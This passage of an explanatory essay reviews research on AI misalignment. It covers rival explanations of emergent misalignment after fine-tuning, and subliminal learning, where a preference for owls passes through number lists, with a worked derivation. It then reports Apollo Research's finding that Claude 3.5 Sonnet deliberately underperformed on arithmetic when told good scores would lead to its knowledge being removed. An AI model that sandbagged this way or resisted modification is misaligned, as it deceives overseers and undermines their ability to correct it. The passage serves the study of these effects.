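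On a rival account, fine-tuning brings out a character the model already had. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identified a small set of directions in the original model's activations that four unrelated kinds of bad training data share. Blocking those directions throughout fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to a model that had never been fine-tuned raised broad misalignment to as much as 45.4%.

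Li and colleagues reject the persona explanation. Models fine-tuned on medical and on financial advice had similar misalignment directions, but the direction from insecure code had almost nothing in common with the medical one (similarity −0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from a model trained on bad medical advice made it more misaligned. The two groups may have looked at different kinds of data. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* has the stronger type of evidence because it reports interventions on the model in both directions, while Li and colleagues' main result is a correlation. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) treats the question as open, since the proposed explanations rest on different models and training setups and nobody can yet test one against another.

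Both explanations came after the effect was observed. Li and colleagues' measure needs only the original model and the fine-tuning data, so anyone could register a prediction for a new dataset before fine-tuning on it.

### Preferences passed on through numbers

*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud et al., 2025) presents a stranger case, because it includes a theorem about the effect it reports. Cloud and colleagues instructed a language model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They removed anything that looked like a hidden message, then fine-tuned a copy of the original model on the lists. The copy began to name owls as its favourite animal far more often. This happened only when the two models started from the same weights or very similar ones.

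The theorem relies on little more than the first-order approximation behind the neural tangent kernel. Call the first model the teacher and the copy the student. Suppose that training the teacher to prefer owls raises one of its weights, a, by 0.1. The teacher's output on the number task has a sensitivity of 0.2 to a and 0.5 to another weight, b, so the output shifts by 0.02. A student that copies this output with a learning rate of 1 raises a by 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.004 and b by 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01. The student was trained only on numbers, but its a has moved in the same direction as the teacher's, and the preference for owls depends on a.

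In general, if the teacher's weights moved by Δ_T and the student takes one small step Δ_S towards the teacher's outputs, then

Δ_T · Δ_S = η Σ (J · Δ_T)²

where J is the sensitivity of an output to all the weights, η is the learning rate, and the sum runs over the outputs that the student copies. A sum of squares cannot be negative. The student therefore never moves away from the teacher, whatever the subject of the lesson, and unless the sum is zero, a small enough step also lowers the loss on whatever the teacher had been trained to do. If the student starts from different weights, its a may have nothing to do with owls, and the guarantee disappears.

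The argument is short, and anyone could have made it after Jacot and colleagues published the kernel equation in 2018, but nobody seems to have done so before the experiments. It guarantees only the direction of change for a single small step, while real fine-tuning takes many steps. It therefore can't be used to predict whether the student will develop a strong preference for owls or only dislike them slightly less. Theorists could probably have predicted subliminal learning from existing theory, but they were not looking at that question.

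### Wrong answers on purpose

Deliberate underperformance is much harder to connect to any of the theories. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, documented it in *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024). It gave language models arithmetic questions and files they could read first. In one version, a file said that the developers would remove a model's knowledge of arithmetic if the model answered more than half of the questions correctly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 99% of the questions correctly when the files gave it a reason to do well, and 34% when they gave it a reason to do badly.

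In some tests, Apollo instructed the models to pursue a goal for which arithmetic would be useful. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also underperformed without that instruction.

AI safety researchers had warned for years that a capable model might underperform on purpose. They reasoned from what such a model might want, and did not estimate when this would happen or how large the effect would be. The theories of deep learning describe networks that fit data, and none of them includes a quantity that represents how a model regards its task.
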